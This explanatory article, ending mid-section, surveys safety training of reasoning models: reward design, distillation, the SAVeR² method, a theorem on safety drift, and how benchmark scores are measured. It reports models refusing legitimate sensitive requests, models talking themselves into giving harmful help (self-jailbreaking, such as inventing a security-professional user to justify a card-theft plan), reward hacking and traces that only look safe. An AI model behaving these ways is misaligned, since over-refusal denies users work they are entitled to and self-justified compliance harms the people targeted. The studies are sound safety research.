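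With five requests that should be refused for every one that should be answered, a model that refused everything would pass 83% of the safety tasks, and one that answered everything would pass 17%. The reward still favours a model that can tell the requests apart, since it could pass every task. But when a model is unsure, refusing is more likely to pass. Reflection added an opposing incentive in its helpfulness training, a separate penalty for unwarranted refusals.

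The overall effect still reflected the training mix. On Reflection's own conversation test, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection had noticed the same pattern in earlier versions.

Model size also changed the balance between safety and over-refusal. In an earlier comparison with the same data and recipe, increasing the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusals by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A larger model may be better at recognising harmless requests, but one comparison can't distinguish this from a general shift towards answering.

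Reflection also worked out roughly how quickly reinforcement learning spreads a behaviour such as refusing. If a fraction π of responses show the behaviour, and L is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π), then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π).

Here g is the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half of the responses show the behaviour but only about 0.01 when 1% do, so the rare behaviour's odds change about 25 times more slowly.

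After fitting the constant on one training run, Reflection used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs, and the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. This is a practical reason to put safety examples, even a few, into supervised fine-tuning first. They made up 1.6% of the examples in the alignment teacher's fine-tuning. Reflection collected them over several rounds, each time adding prompts that had led the latest model to help with something harmful or refuse something harmless.

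Beam's final scores were 88.9% for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and 81.5% for complying with harmless ones. The averages hide a fairly steep slope:

| Kind of request | Desired response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but legitimate | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an innocent or unclear purpose | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

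Beam left more than a quarter of the sensitive but legitimate requests unanswered. Most people would rarely notice, because Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 ordinary prompts from real users and redirected 1.1%, much like other open models. The lack of answers mainly affects people who ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons, such as nurses or security researchers.

Reflection's test uses nearly the same scoring rule as its reward, and the company used the test throughout development. The Qwen team changed judges before testing, which was a stronger check on reward hacking. Reflection compared its test judge's labels with human labels on 600 responses and found 91.5% agreement. This agreement supports the judge's labels, but not the rule that turns them into passes and failures.

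### Safety gains in a separate teacher

To merge the two teachers, Reflection used *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own responses and one or more teachers score them. The score isn't a single number for the whole response. At each position in the text, the student and the teacher both assign probabilities to every possible next piece, and training reduces the gap

D_KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v),

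where p_v and q_v are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to piece v.

Suppose only two openings are possible, one leading to refusal and one to compliance. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It reaches zero when the student also gives 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike GRPO, training to reduce this gap moves the student towards refusing even if every response it samples is harmful.

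Reflection used no other reward at this stage, so no judge checked whether the student's responses were safe. In effect, a response now counted as safe if the alignment teacher would probably have written it.

The student did not copy its teacher exactly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, distillation lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If the changes compound, the released model refused harmful requests about 3.5% more often than the alignment teacher had after supervised fine-tuning, and complied with harmless ones about 1.6% less often. Working back from the final scores gives approximate levels for each stage:

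| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher after supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| Alignment teacher after reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| Released model after distillation | 89% | 82% |

Distillation therefore lost roughly half of the gain in refusals but recovered most of the lost helpfulness. This looks like a rather good tradeoff, and many users would prefer the merged model to the teacher. But someone who tested only the alignment teacher would have overestimated how often Beam refuses harmful requests.

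Reflection does not explain the reversal. One likely reason is that the student started from an earlier checkpoint rather than from the alignment teacher's weights. It learned from both teachers' supervised examples and some of their responses, and was then distilled from both. The agentic teacher supervised all the coding, mathematics and search tasks, and the alignment teacher supervised all the safety tasks. For instruction following and long documents, Reflection picked one of the two teachers at random for each response.

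This division creates a risk that Reflection calls "split-braining", in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. Reflection tested for it by putting hard reasoning problems into ordinary conversations, and the models still reasoned well. But they sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment teacher had taught them.

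That test didn't measure refusals, and Beam's safety tasks did include agents using tools. Still, if a harmful request looks exactly like a routine programming job, the model might respond with habits it learned from the agentic teacher, and a safety test made up of chat messages would not detect this. The same question arises for Nemotron 3 Ultra, because NVIDIA merged more than ten teachers into it over two rounds.

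### Judging by a written policy

A reward model trained on labelled responses, like DeepSeek's, stores its definition of safety in its weights, where nobody can read it. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI developed and used for gpt-oss, starts from a written policy instead.

Reflection followed the first half of the method to create Beam's supervised examples. A model received the safety policy and a request, then wrote several traces and answers. A judge discarded those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining traces to read as general reasoning about safety instead of quotations from the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the prompts and trained on these examples, so Beam had to learn to apply the principles without seeing them.

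In OpenAI's version, reinforcement learning comes next. A judge receives the policy and the model's answers, but not the traces, and scores the answers against the policy. This fits OpenAI's decision not to train gpt-oss's traces directly. The Qwen team's reward, by contrast, also penalised unsafe traces.

With a written policy, people can find a bad rule and change it without relabelling thousands of responses. But a judge still has to decide whether an answer breaks a rule, so reward hacking remains possible.

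OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss was largely about when to refuse. With GPT-5, in August 2025, the company introduced *safe-completions*, a form of training that judges the output and its likely harm instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. One score, s, measures how well the response stays within the safety policy, with larger deductions for more severe violations. Another, h, measures how helpful it is, and a refusal that offers a useful alternative can earn some of this. The reward is their product:

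R = h × s, with both scores between 0 and 1.

Take a request to explain how burglar alarms fail, which could come from an installer or a burglar. These scores are invented for illustration:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for disabling a particular model | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Common weaknesses in general terms, and how to fix them | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

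The general answer wins easily, and the model doesn't need to guess who is asking. Under Beam's rule, the outcome depends on that guess. The same general answer passes if the request counts as harmless but fails if it counts as harmful, because Reflection classifies a response as an answer even when it stays general or withholds details. Reflection acknowledges that some of these failing responses may be safe.

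Multiplying the scores also means that a response with a safety score of zero gets zero reward, however helpful it is. But the reward scores each output separately, and several mild answers can add up to a harmful one. An attacker who gets a little help each time may prefer a model that tries to be useful to one that stops the conversation.

### SAVeR²: four signals instead of one

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that a single verdict on a whole response is too coarse for reasoning models, because the trace and the answer can disagree. For harmful prompts, they give a response four scores and add them up:

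R = R_reasoning + α₁R_harmless + α₂R_consistent + α₃R_useful.

The first score measures whether the trace explicitly assesses the safety of the request. The second measures whether both the trace and the answer are free of harmful content, and the third measures whether the trace and the answer agree. The last rewards constructive advice beyond a clear refusal. Each score has a default weight of 1.

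GPT-4o does the scoring. For most of the scores, another model first writes notes on the prompt, such as which harmful details to look for and what safe advice would help. These notes make the grader's job more concrete, but they can be wrong.

Sun and colleagues compared their method, SAVeR², with plain GRPO, which used a single safety verdict. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On a test that grades answers and traces separately, 98.8% of answers were safe after GRPO and 98.9% after SAVeR², so grading only the answers would not have distinguished the two models. But GRPO raised the share of safe traces only from 24.6% to 27.3%, while SAVeR² raised it to 77.9%.

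Some of SAVeR²'s gain comes from matching the reward to the test. The method trains a model to write an explicit safety assessment in its trace, so the model is likely to score well on a test of the trace. As with DeepSeek-R1, the traces may only look safer.

Sun and colleagues removed one signal at a time and found that the second mattered most. Without it, the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. A model can evidently still give harmful help when it assesses the request, keeps its answer consistent with its trace and offers useful advice. Because the reward adds the four scores, high scores on the other three signals can partly offset a low score on the second. Multiplying the scores would prevent this.

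The method also tries to protect the model's general ability. Each training step combines an update direction for safety, g_s, with one for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), their inner product is −1 and the corrected direction is (0, 2). The corrected safety update no longer works against reasoning, but it is also weaker. The correction holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning task in the training mix. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%.

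The team also applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through DeepSeek's own safety stage. Safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and safe traces from 38.0% to 73.0%. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The four scores apply only to harmful prompts, and training on those alone brought back the problem of the guard-only reward. Sun and colleagues therefore added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For these, the trace should end with the conclusion that the request is harmless, and the answer should be consistent with it and helpful. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without these prompts, and includes three supervised methods, SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. The figures are averages over three over-refusal tests and two safety tests.

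| Model or method | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Including harmless prompts in training more than halved over-refusal and lowered safety by about three points, a better balance than any of the three supervised methods. Even so, the model refused harmless requests almost five times as often as before its safety training. It did worst on test prompts from FalseReject, which also supplied its harmless training prompts. It refused 39% of these test prompts, up from 8% before safety training.

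## Whether training for reasoning weakens safety

Before its safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model in the SAVeR² experiments responded safely to only about half of the harmful requests. Its developers had trained it to reason, and that training may have made it less likely to refuse. Whether later safety training restores refusals, and whether doing so weakens reasoning, are separate questions.

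### Refusals lost to harmless training

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them to reason on harmless material such as mathematics, science and code. Yong and Bach gave each model 313 direct requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. The models from which the developers had started gave harmful help on fewer than 5% of them. The reasoning models did so on 60% to 95%. (The judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and the threshold for harm was 2, so fairly mild help counted.)

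The models could still tell harmful requests from safe ones. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the same prompts as safe or unsafe, they were right 95–99% of the time. The reasoning traces suggest that the models reasoned their way past their own refusals without any trick from the user, which Yong and Bach call *self-jailbreaking*. In response to a request for a plan to steal shoppers' card details, one model's trace described card theft as a serious crime, then raised the possibility that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though the user had mentioned no such job. The model then produced the plan. Other traces included assumptions that the request was for a story or for teaching, or speculation about legal exceptions.

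More than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces also recognised that the request was harmful. Self-jailbreaking doesn't seem to come from imitation, because Yong and Bach found none of its usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the 1,000 examples used to train one group of models, s1.1. But it appeared in only about 20–60% of the harmful responses, so something else must explain many of the failures.

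An excuse in a trace might also have no effect, because the model would have complied without it. To check, Yong and Bach looked at the activations of s1.1-7B, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They identified one direction in these numbers that tracks compliance and another that tracks how harmful the request appears to the model. In 102 cases, they stopped the trace at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse. On average, the original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed compliance by −0.2 and harmfulness by 0.1. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also brought back refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses contribute to compliance, at least in one small model.

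Yong and Bach's proposed remedy was to add just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 used for s1.1-7B and repeat the training. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Yet about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the reasoning trace. The extra examples mostly made the model less likely to act on its excuses for complying.

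### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case because it went through a safety RL stage as well as reasoning training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a reasoning trace. The paper also compares Meta's Llama 3.3 with the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on examples generated by R1. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on AIR-Bench, a set of prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies, and on two cybersecurity tests.

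| Model | AIR-Bench | Help with cyberattacks | Misuse of a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 |
| Distilled R1 70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 |

R1 was safer than V3 on the broad policy test and much less safe in cybersecurity. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 is more prone than V3 to give harmful information. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model rather than from the finished V3. The two models therefore differ in all their post-training, including anything they learned about safety.

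The Llama pair is closer to a before-and-after test, and its reasoning model did worse than Llama 3.3 on all three measures. It also did worse on a fourth, a set of simulated phishing conversations in which the model was told to deceive someone. Llama 3.3 stayed safe in 4% of those conversations, and the distilled reasoning model in none.

Counting unsafe responses understates the change, because a more capable model can give more effective help with harmful tasks. In the phishing test, both DeepSeek models attempted the deception every time, but R1 scored 3.78 out of 5 for persuasion, compared with 2.58 for V3.

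### A theorem about safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that erosion isn't inevitable. Their subject is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They derive a limit on how far such training can move a model's safety, starting from these premises:

1. For a prompt x, the model first picks one of a finite number of paths r, roughly a pattern of reasoning, and then writes a response along it.
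2. The path and the prompt together fix the probability that the response is correct, g(r), and the probability that it is safe, s(r).
3. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, and reaches the best possible policy.

The third premise includes the KL penalty that DeepSeek also used. From these premises, the trained model's probability of choosing a path is

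p*(r | x) = p_ref(r | x) · w(r) / Z(x), where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β).

Here p_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training shifts probability towards paths that lead to correct answers, and shifts it further when β is small. The change in average safety follows directly:

safety after − safety before = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

with the covariance and the average E taken under the reference model. If successful paths are also the unsafe ones, the covariance is negative and safety falls.

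Cho and colleagues then add a fourth premise, that success and safety are statistically independent for the given prompt. The covariance is then zero, so safety doesn't change. Their proof that the training preserves safety relies on this premise. They also show that, without independence, safety changes by at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of the distance between the trained model and the reference.

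Suppose a model is rewarded for working code and receives a harmful programming request. The reference model refuses half the time, refusing never earns the reward, and complying always does. The best policy then refuses 27% of the time with β = 1 and practically never with β = 0.001. The fourth premise fails completely in this case because only unsafe responses earn the reward.

### What the theorem leaves out

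A typical maths training run contains no harmful requests. The reward and the KL penalty for moving away from the reference are both averages over the training prompts, so neither applies to a request outside that set. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward would be zero outside its target task. That would preserve safety on harmful requests if they were among the training prompts, since every path would then get the same weight. When harmful requests are absent, any change in refusals comes from the parameters that all prompts share, and an update that improves algebra can alter a refusal. The theorem treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover this kind of erosion, which Yong and Bach measured.

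The worst-case limit is also loose. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones. At 0.001, a one-percentage-point advantage in a path's chance of success multiplies its relative weight by about 22,000 (e¹⁰). If each path either always or never succeeds, and the reference model succeeds with probability q, the limit at such a small β is about √(1/q − 1). This allows safety to change by 33 percentage points when q = 0.9 and by 100, the largest possible change, when q = 0.5. In practice, training usually stops well before the optimum, which may protect refusals more than the penalty does.

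The theorem doesn't cover attackers either. Even where training leaves safety unchanged, the model is only as safe as the reference model, so a jailbreak that worked before training would still work afterwards. The result doesn't extend to supervised fine-tuning, and it gives little assurance about learned rewards for helpfulness, which can be higher for a harmful answer than for a refusal, much as the reward for code is in the example.

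### Do the findings conflict?

Cho and colleagues also ran experiments comparing six models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the models they started from. On five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by an average of 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

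Individual models differ a good deal from the average. The table shows results for some of them: the percentage of harmful responses to 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection and the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests.

| Model | Harmful responses | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 77.2 | 10.0 |
| After RL on maths | 17.1 | 76.2 | 16.7 |
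| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 81.6 | 13.3 |
| After RL on maths | 15.7 | 82.2 | 16.7 |
| After supervised training (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 93.2 | 60.0 |
| After supervised training (s1.1) | 50.3 | 91.6 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| After RL on maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 52.6 | 80.2 | 24.0 |

The improvement came largely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which refused few requests before the training. The 32-billion-parameter chat model started with the best safety record, and its harmful responses rose by more than half. That is far less damage than supervised training caused, but the standard errors of about one point are too small to explain the increase.

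The supervised models also improved much more. OpenThinker's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose by about 47 points, while reinforcement learning added about 3 to the same starting model. A run that barely changes a model's ability might be expected to leave its refusals mostly unchanged. The SimpleRL-Zoo model is better evidence for reinforcement learning, since it gained a lot in mathematics without becoming more harmful, but it started with a poor level of safety. None of the reinforcement learning runs produced a large gain in reasoning from a chat model that refused reliably, which is the case developers care about most.

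The two papers agree on supervised training. Both tested s1.1-32B and found that it gave much more harmful help after this training. They seem to conflict on reinforcement learning, because Yong and Bach list two models whose reasoning training used reinforcement learning alone, UniReason and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, and these also gave harmful help on most requests.

Some of the difference comes from measurement. Cho and colleagues' classifier ignored vague or minimal help, while *Self-Jailbreaking* used a lower threshold that could count it. The models also differed in starting point, training data and amount of training. Settling the question would require training two copies of one well-behaved chat model, one by each method, to the same reasoning score and then comparing their refusals. Until someone does this, it seems likely that checkable rewards do less damage than supervised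 reasoning traces, but they may still do some.

In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), its paper on a model trained largely with reinforcement learning, Shanghai AI Lab also reports that safety tends to fade when a model is trained further on complex tasks. The lab therefore trained general ability first, then safety and general ability together.

### Restoring refusals

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared three ways of restoring safety. The first was supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 worked examples of safety reasoning, or on one of two larger sets, SafeChain and R2D-R1. The second was *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning to make the safe one relatively more likely. The third was reinforcement learning, which used STAR-1's prompts without its responses and an existing reward model to score the trained model's answers.

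The table shows results for two model families. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions, and a reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. The AIR-Bench figures here are the share of refusals. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last two columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, Qwen 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
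| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.5 | 68.3 |
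| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning had the best safety scores in both model families, but its lead over supervised training on STAR-1 was modest. The choice of supervised examples mattered more than the choice of method. Supervised training on SafeChain did not improve the distilled model's safety and made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe.

Results for the third family, IBM's Granite, show another weakness of training on fixed examples. STAR-1 raised the distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Granite started from a higher score and so had less to gain, but the distilled model still finished ahead of it. Jia and colleagues attribute this to STAR-1's traces, which came from DeepSeek-R1 and so resemble what a model distilled from R1 already writes. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because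 a model trains on its own responses, and Jia and colleagues report that the method's advantage extended to Granite.

They also offer an explanation for the better reasoning scores. They measured the model's uncertainty about what comes next at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a trace may change course. Both methods reduced this uncertainty on unsafe prompts. On mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after supervised training but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They interpret this as a sign that supervised training narrows the search for solutions. That fits poorly with their results on AIME, where the supervised model scored slightly higher than the untrained one.

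More importantly, Jia and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests and performance on exam questions, but not over-refusal or resistance to targeted attacks. The Qwen team's guard-only model, which refused many harmless requests, would also have scored very well on such tests. Jia and colleagues' results support reinforcement learning as a good way to restore refusals of the kind tested, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But their results, together with Chen and colleagues' mixed results on the same question, don't show that it is always the better choice.

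### How much safety reasoning a model needs

If long reasoning traces give a model more room to justify unsafe answers, shorter ones might work just as well. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, using supervised fine-tuning on four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones, varying only the style of the safety reasoning.

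Zhang and colleagues first collected ordinary responses from DeepSeek-R1 and kept those that an automated filter judged safe. Training on these helped surprisingly little. Many of the reasoning traces showed what they call *weak vacillation*, in which the model rejects the harmful core of a request but wavers over the harmless-looking part around it, such as an instruction to play a character. The filter kept these traces because they contained nothing harmful, and their share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing every other risky pattern did not change the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%.

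Zhang and colleagues then had R1 write long traces in which it refused without wavering. They had GPT-4o write either short traces or traces that followed a fixed checklist of eight kinds of harm. The last set paired empty traces with a standard refusal. The table averages their results over the four models. The attack success rate combines direct requests with two automated attacks, one that rewrites requests persuasively and one that revises them in response to the model's replies.

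| Safety reasoning in training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary R1 traces | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| Improved long traces | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short traces | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Checklist | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Empty traces | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Short traces and checklists worked about as well as long traces. Each attack was tested with only 50 harmful questions, so the small differences among the three mean little. The extra text in the long traces covered matters that rarely changed the verdict, such as whether the user was merely curious. The user's curiosity is also a common excuse in self-jailbreaking.

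Leaving out the reasoning altogether was much worse. It made almost no difference to safety in the 7-billion-parameter model, and it cut the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 52.2%. Training a reasoning model to skip its trace on some prompts can apparently disrupt its reasoning on others. In Qwen3-14B, empty traces cut attack success to 1.3%, but the score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

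### The price in reasoning ability

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that safety training tends to make models worse at mathematics and programming, a loss one group called a "safety tax". They describe reasoning in their own models as largely unaffected. That is fair for two of the models, but the improved long traces lowered the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 47.2% to 41.9% and that of Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 76.6%. Checklists lowered these models' scores by 1.9 points and 1 point, respectively.

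The size of the loss also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the learning rate well above the best setting made the model both less safe and markedly worse at reasoning. Doubling the safety examples to 2,000 left reasoning stable.

Shanghai AI Lab claims the opposite, that safety and capability can improve together. It trained SafeWork-R1 from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images. The lab began with supervised training on long reasoning traces, then used reinforcement learning to improve general ability, then safety and general ability jointly, then to shorten the model's reasoning, and finally to train it to use web searches. The average score on four safety tests rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, and the average on five tests of general ability rose from 61.2% to 68.9%.

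Both gains are large, but safety training may still have reduced them. The original model had no comparable reasoning training, so some improvement on hard problems was expected with or without safety training. Measuring the effect of the safety tasks would require comparing the finished model with one given the same general training without them, but Shanghai AI Lab compares it only with the original.

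A second experiment comes closer, because the lab applied its reinforcement learning to a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help on StrongREJECT | 62.0% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests accepted (XSTest) | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| GPQA | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| MATH-500 | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 67.1% | 74.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.9% | 50.5% |

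This is a strong result because the model became much safer without refusing more harmless requests, and it gained 7.1 points on AIME and 8.6 on LiveCodeBench. The small losses on GPQA and MATH-500 are about the size of the 1.2-point GPQA loss that Jia and colleagues found after training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. But the training again included general tasks, which could easily have hidden a further loss from the safety tasks.

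If safety training lowers reasoning scores by a point or two, that may not matter much to a developer, because a little more general training can probably make up the loss and give the customer a model that is both safer and better at reasoning. The loss matters more to someone with a small budget and no general training data who adds safety training to a finished model, as many users of open weights would have to.

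Safety training can also weaken a model in ways that tests of mathematics and science don't measure. It made R1 refuse more questions, for example, which lowered its score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. SafeWork-R1's score on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. That fall is larger than the model's average gain in general ability, though Shanghai AI Lab calls it "no significant drop".

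## What a benchmark safety score measures

Nearly all the safety gains in these experiments are differences between *benchmark* scores. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Most safety benchmarks compute something of the form

S = Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/k) Σⱼ v(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ).

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢⱼ is the j-th of the model's k responses to it, and v is the credit the judge gives a response, often 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The weights wᵢ add to 1. The tester chooses the prompts, the number of responses, the judge, the credit for a refusal, and the weights. Each choice can change S by ten points or more, even when the model stays the same.

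### Five collections of prompts

Researchers published 102 safety benchmarks between 2018 and early 2024, but testers had used only 12 of them on leading models, according to a count cited by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*. Five collections come up repeatedly in work on open reasoning models:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation, chemical and biological harm and other misuse; 100 ask for copyrighted text |
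| StrongREJECT | 313 | Plain harmful requests, with a rubric for grading how much a response helps |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 similar ones that are unsafe |
| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 for training, 2,210 for testing | Synthetic harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised with tactics from real chat logs |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | Requests covering 314 kinds of risk that appear in government regulations or company policies |

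A safety score depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If testers give credit for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, a model that refuses everything scores 100% on HarmBench, about 90% on WildJailbreak's test set and 44% on XSTest.

The definition of harm also differs between benchmarks. AIR-Bench covers political persuasion and advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine, so a model can lose points for answers that many users want. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3 scored only 39% and DeepSeek-R1 only 52% on AIR-Bench in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

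Two testers can also run quite different tests under the same name. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 kinds of attack to its requests and used a classifier built on Llama-2-13B as judge. Stanford's HELM Safety project puts each request to the model directly and uses its own judge, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a catalogue of benchmark results. A high score on the direct version supports claim 1, that the model refuses plain requests like those tested, but gives little evidence for claim 3, that the model resists people who attack it. The catalogue also marks the direct version as saturated, which usually means that many models score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart.

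Most benchmark prompts are single messages that researchers or other models wrote for testing. MLCommons, an industry consortium, lists this as a limitation of its own test in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, since real malicious or vulnerable users may write differently and keep a conversation going. It adds that a good grade means low risk relative to other available models, so a model with a good grade could still pose considerable risk.

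### One response or five

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request one time and comply with the same request the next. Many benchmarks sample one response per prompt.

Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published a test of 15 open-weight models on 3 December 2026. It picked 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations with AI models, and ran each one five times on each model. The models worked as agents in a sandbox with no internet connection, and another model judged whether they had helped. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), they complied in about 15% of runs on average. When Arena counted a request as failed if the model complied in any of its five runs, the average rose to 28.8%.

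The least safe model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and with 68.3% of requests at least once in five runs. If every request had the same 44.2% chance in each run, the model would have complied at least once with 1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵, or about 95%, of requests. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain requests. The model never complied with about a third of them and complied repeatedly with many of the others. Testing a single response per prompt can't reveal this pattern, because it gives the same expected score to a model that always helps with the same 44% of requests and to one that helps with any request 44% of the time. The second model will eventually help with any request if someone keeps asking.

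With agents, the tester also has to decide which part of a run to judge. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after taking an action. A judge that reads only the final message would record these as refusals. The model complied in 26.9% of runs that opened with a tool call and 2.1% of runs that opened with text. Writing first may help a model refuse, but models may also tend to write first when they are about to refuse.

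### The judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge catches a share s of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. A model whose true unsafe rate is u then appears to have a rate of

u′ = s·u + f·(1 − u).

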